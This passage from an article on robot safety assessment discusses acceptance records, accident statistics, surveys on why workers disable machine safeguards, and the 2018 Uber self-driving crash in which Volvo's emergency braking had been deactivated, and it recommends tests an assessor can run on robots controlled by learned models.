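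During an inspection, the assessor can compare the controller's checksum with the one in the acceptance record. If they match, the settings are almost certainly the same, since a random change has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of producing the same 32-bit checksum. But the settings may have been wrong from the start, and a checksum can't show whether a scanner has been tilted or a heavier gripper fitted.

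The 2025 edition also requires the manufacturer to verify and validate the robot's design and safety functions. Annex G, a table of almost 19 pages, matches each design requirement with methods of checking it. One method is to review the risk assessment or a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part could fail and the effects of each failure. Hartmann and colleagues call Annex G normative (binding) in one place and informative (guidance only) in another. The main text requires verification either way, but a manufacturer who wants to use a different method should check in the standard whether the annex is binding.

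Annex D provides a template for the PL, response time and other data of each safety function. An integrator can extend it into a record of the complete application by adding:

- the checksum, the software versions and the exact version of the learned model
- the position, height and angle of every sensor
- the gripper, the rated payload and the objects used in the tests
- the result of every trial, including failures
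- the hazards that the safety layer doesn't cover

A photograph of each sensor and a floor plan make it easier to notice later that somebody has moved something.

### What accident records show

Official accident records can show which situations an acceptance test should include. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a study for NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, uses a national census of fatal work injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses severe-injury reports from the US workplace safety regulator. The largest collection of records is in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026).

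| Study | Period | Cases | Main circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 with stationary robots, 7 with mobile ones; maintenance mentioned in 24 |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 with stationary robots, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso; 23 with mobile robots, mainly leg and foot fractures |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 58% contact with objects or equipment; 21% overexertion; 11% falls, slips and trips |

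In 32 of the 41 deaths, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the person. The maintenance tasks described in Layne's records were usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. NIOSH investigated an earlier case in which a driverless forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

An acceptance test should reproduce this situation. The tester blocks a sensor or jams the gripper, clears the obstruction with a long tool, and checks whether the robot moves before someone outside the danger area presses reset. If a learned model directs the robot, the test script should keep sending commands throughout, because the model may have the next task ready as soon as the sensor is clear.

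Maintenance appears in 16 of the 22 deaths from 2005 onwards, compared with 8 of the 19 before then. The descriptions became more detailed over the years, so the increase may partly reflect better records.

Finger amputations show that detecting legs isn't enough. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision avoidance that can detect individual parts of the limbs, which a floor-level scanner with 70 mm resolution can't do.

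The Ohio claims include many injuries that no protective stop could have prevented. About one in five involved overexertion, such as lifting a robot part, and in 19% the robot had no power. Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the claims as collaborative, but they use the term for work such as assembly, material handling and welding. The figure is therefore weak evidence about force-limited arms, which were rare in the study's early years.

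Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have contributed, which is plausible. But they couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers, so other changes in Ohio's factories could also explain the fall.

Even the number of deaths depends on how researchers count them. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, while Layne counted 41 over a period two years longer. Layne notes that there is no unambiguous definition of a robot, and a stricter definition may explain some of the difference.

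All three studies end by 2022, and Layne writes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. The studies can't show how often robots directed by learned models injure people, or whether they do so more often than conventional robots. They do show where people come into contact with moving robots. A robot that follows spoken instructions also jams and needs its sensors cleaned.

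The first news of an accident with a humanoid or mobile robot may be a video or a claim in a lawsuit. An assessor should treat it as an allegation until an investigator has examined the robot and its logs. A short video rarely shows whether the model issued the dangerous command, a person was controlling the robot remotely, or a joint failed.

### Why people disable safeguards

Even a safety layer that passed every test gives no protection once someone disables it. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a 2020–2022 survey of 839 people, most of them workplace safety specialists. Respondents estimated that safeguards were disabled on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. In wood and metal processing, the estimate was 39.6%.

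These are estimates by people who chose to take part, and they cover all kinds of machinery, so the rate for robots could be quite different. Even a much lower rate would matter. If one robot in a hundred ran with its protective stop disabled, the stop would be unavailable ten times as often as in the earlier coverage example, where its failure probability was 10⁻³.

People most often disable safeguards during the same kinds of work that appear in the fatality records. Among respondents, 63% named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52% named set-up and adjustment, and 51% named repair. KANBrief (2012), a German publication on workplace safety and standards, explains that many machines have no safe mode for such tasks. Where one exists, it may block the worker's view or slow the work too much.

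Movable guards, such as doors with a safety switch, seem to be the protective devices that people disable most often. Among respondents, 45% wrote that people disabled these guards frequently or permanently, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers and pressure mats. DGUV attributes the lower figure to these devices getting in the way less. A protective field that repeatedly stops a robot because it detects chairs could lose this advantage.

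Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a manager was aware that someone had disabled a safeguard. Where managers tolerated this, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. More than a fifth of respondents had also seen the manufacturer's staff disable safeguards, typically during installation and commissioning. The acceptance test should therefore take place after these workers have finished.

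It is hard to tell whether the problem is getting smaller, though most respondents thought it was. DGUV describes a 2006 report in which about 1,000 experts estimated that safeguards were disabled on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. But the newer survey report describes the 2006 result as a share of safeguards on metalworking machines, so the two surveys' percentages may not be comparable. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to disabled safeguards and cites the newer survey. That injury figure is only a rough guide, because a survey of specialists can't count injuries.

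When asked what would help, 72% of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, which include cameras that distinguish people from machinery. These would reduce false stops, but the robot could move near a person if the system mistook that person for machinery. A slow, safety-rated mode for clearing jams avoids this risk and still removes much of the incentive to bypass safeguards.

The safety controller can also check for signs that a sensor no longer works as intended. If people and objects normally interrupt a protective field 40 times an hour, a whole shift without an interruption should prompt an inspection.

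### How Uber removed a separate layer

Engineers can also disable a safeguard as part of the design. In March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle that Uber was developing struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had deactivated both for computer-controlled driving.

The Los Angeles Times (2018), citing preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reported that Uber's reason was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to brake in an emergency, but the system wasn't designed to alert them.

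The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the layers failed one after another. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as the car approached at 45 mph (20 m/s), but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. It was also designed not to use emergency braking just to reduce the force of a crash. The operator had been looking towards her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

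At 20 m/s, the car covered about 110 m in those 5.6 seconds, and hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 29 m. The system therefore had time to brake, although a car can't brake for every object it detects 110 m ahead. It is more practical for a slow robot to stop for anything that enters its protective field.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that deactivating Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risk of testing on public roads. This finding doesn't establish that Volvo's brakes would have saved Herzberg. Volvo's system also wasn't a protective stop with a performance level.

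Robot developers may face the same temptation when they add a learned model to a machine that already has obstacle detection. The two systems can interfere with each other, and switching off the older one is the quickest way to get smooth movement. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own system was driving, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk. An assessor should ask for a list of all the machine's original safety functions and check that each one still works while the learned model is in control.
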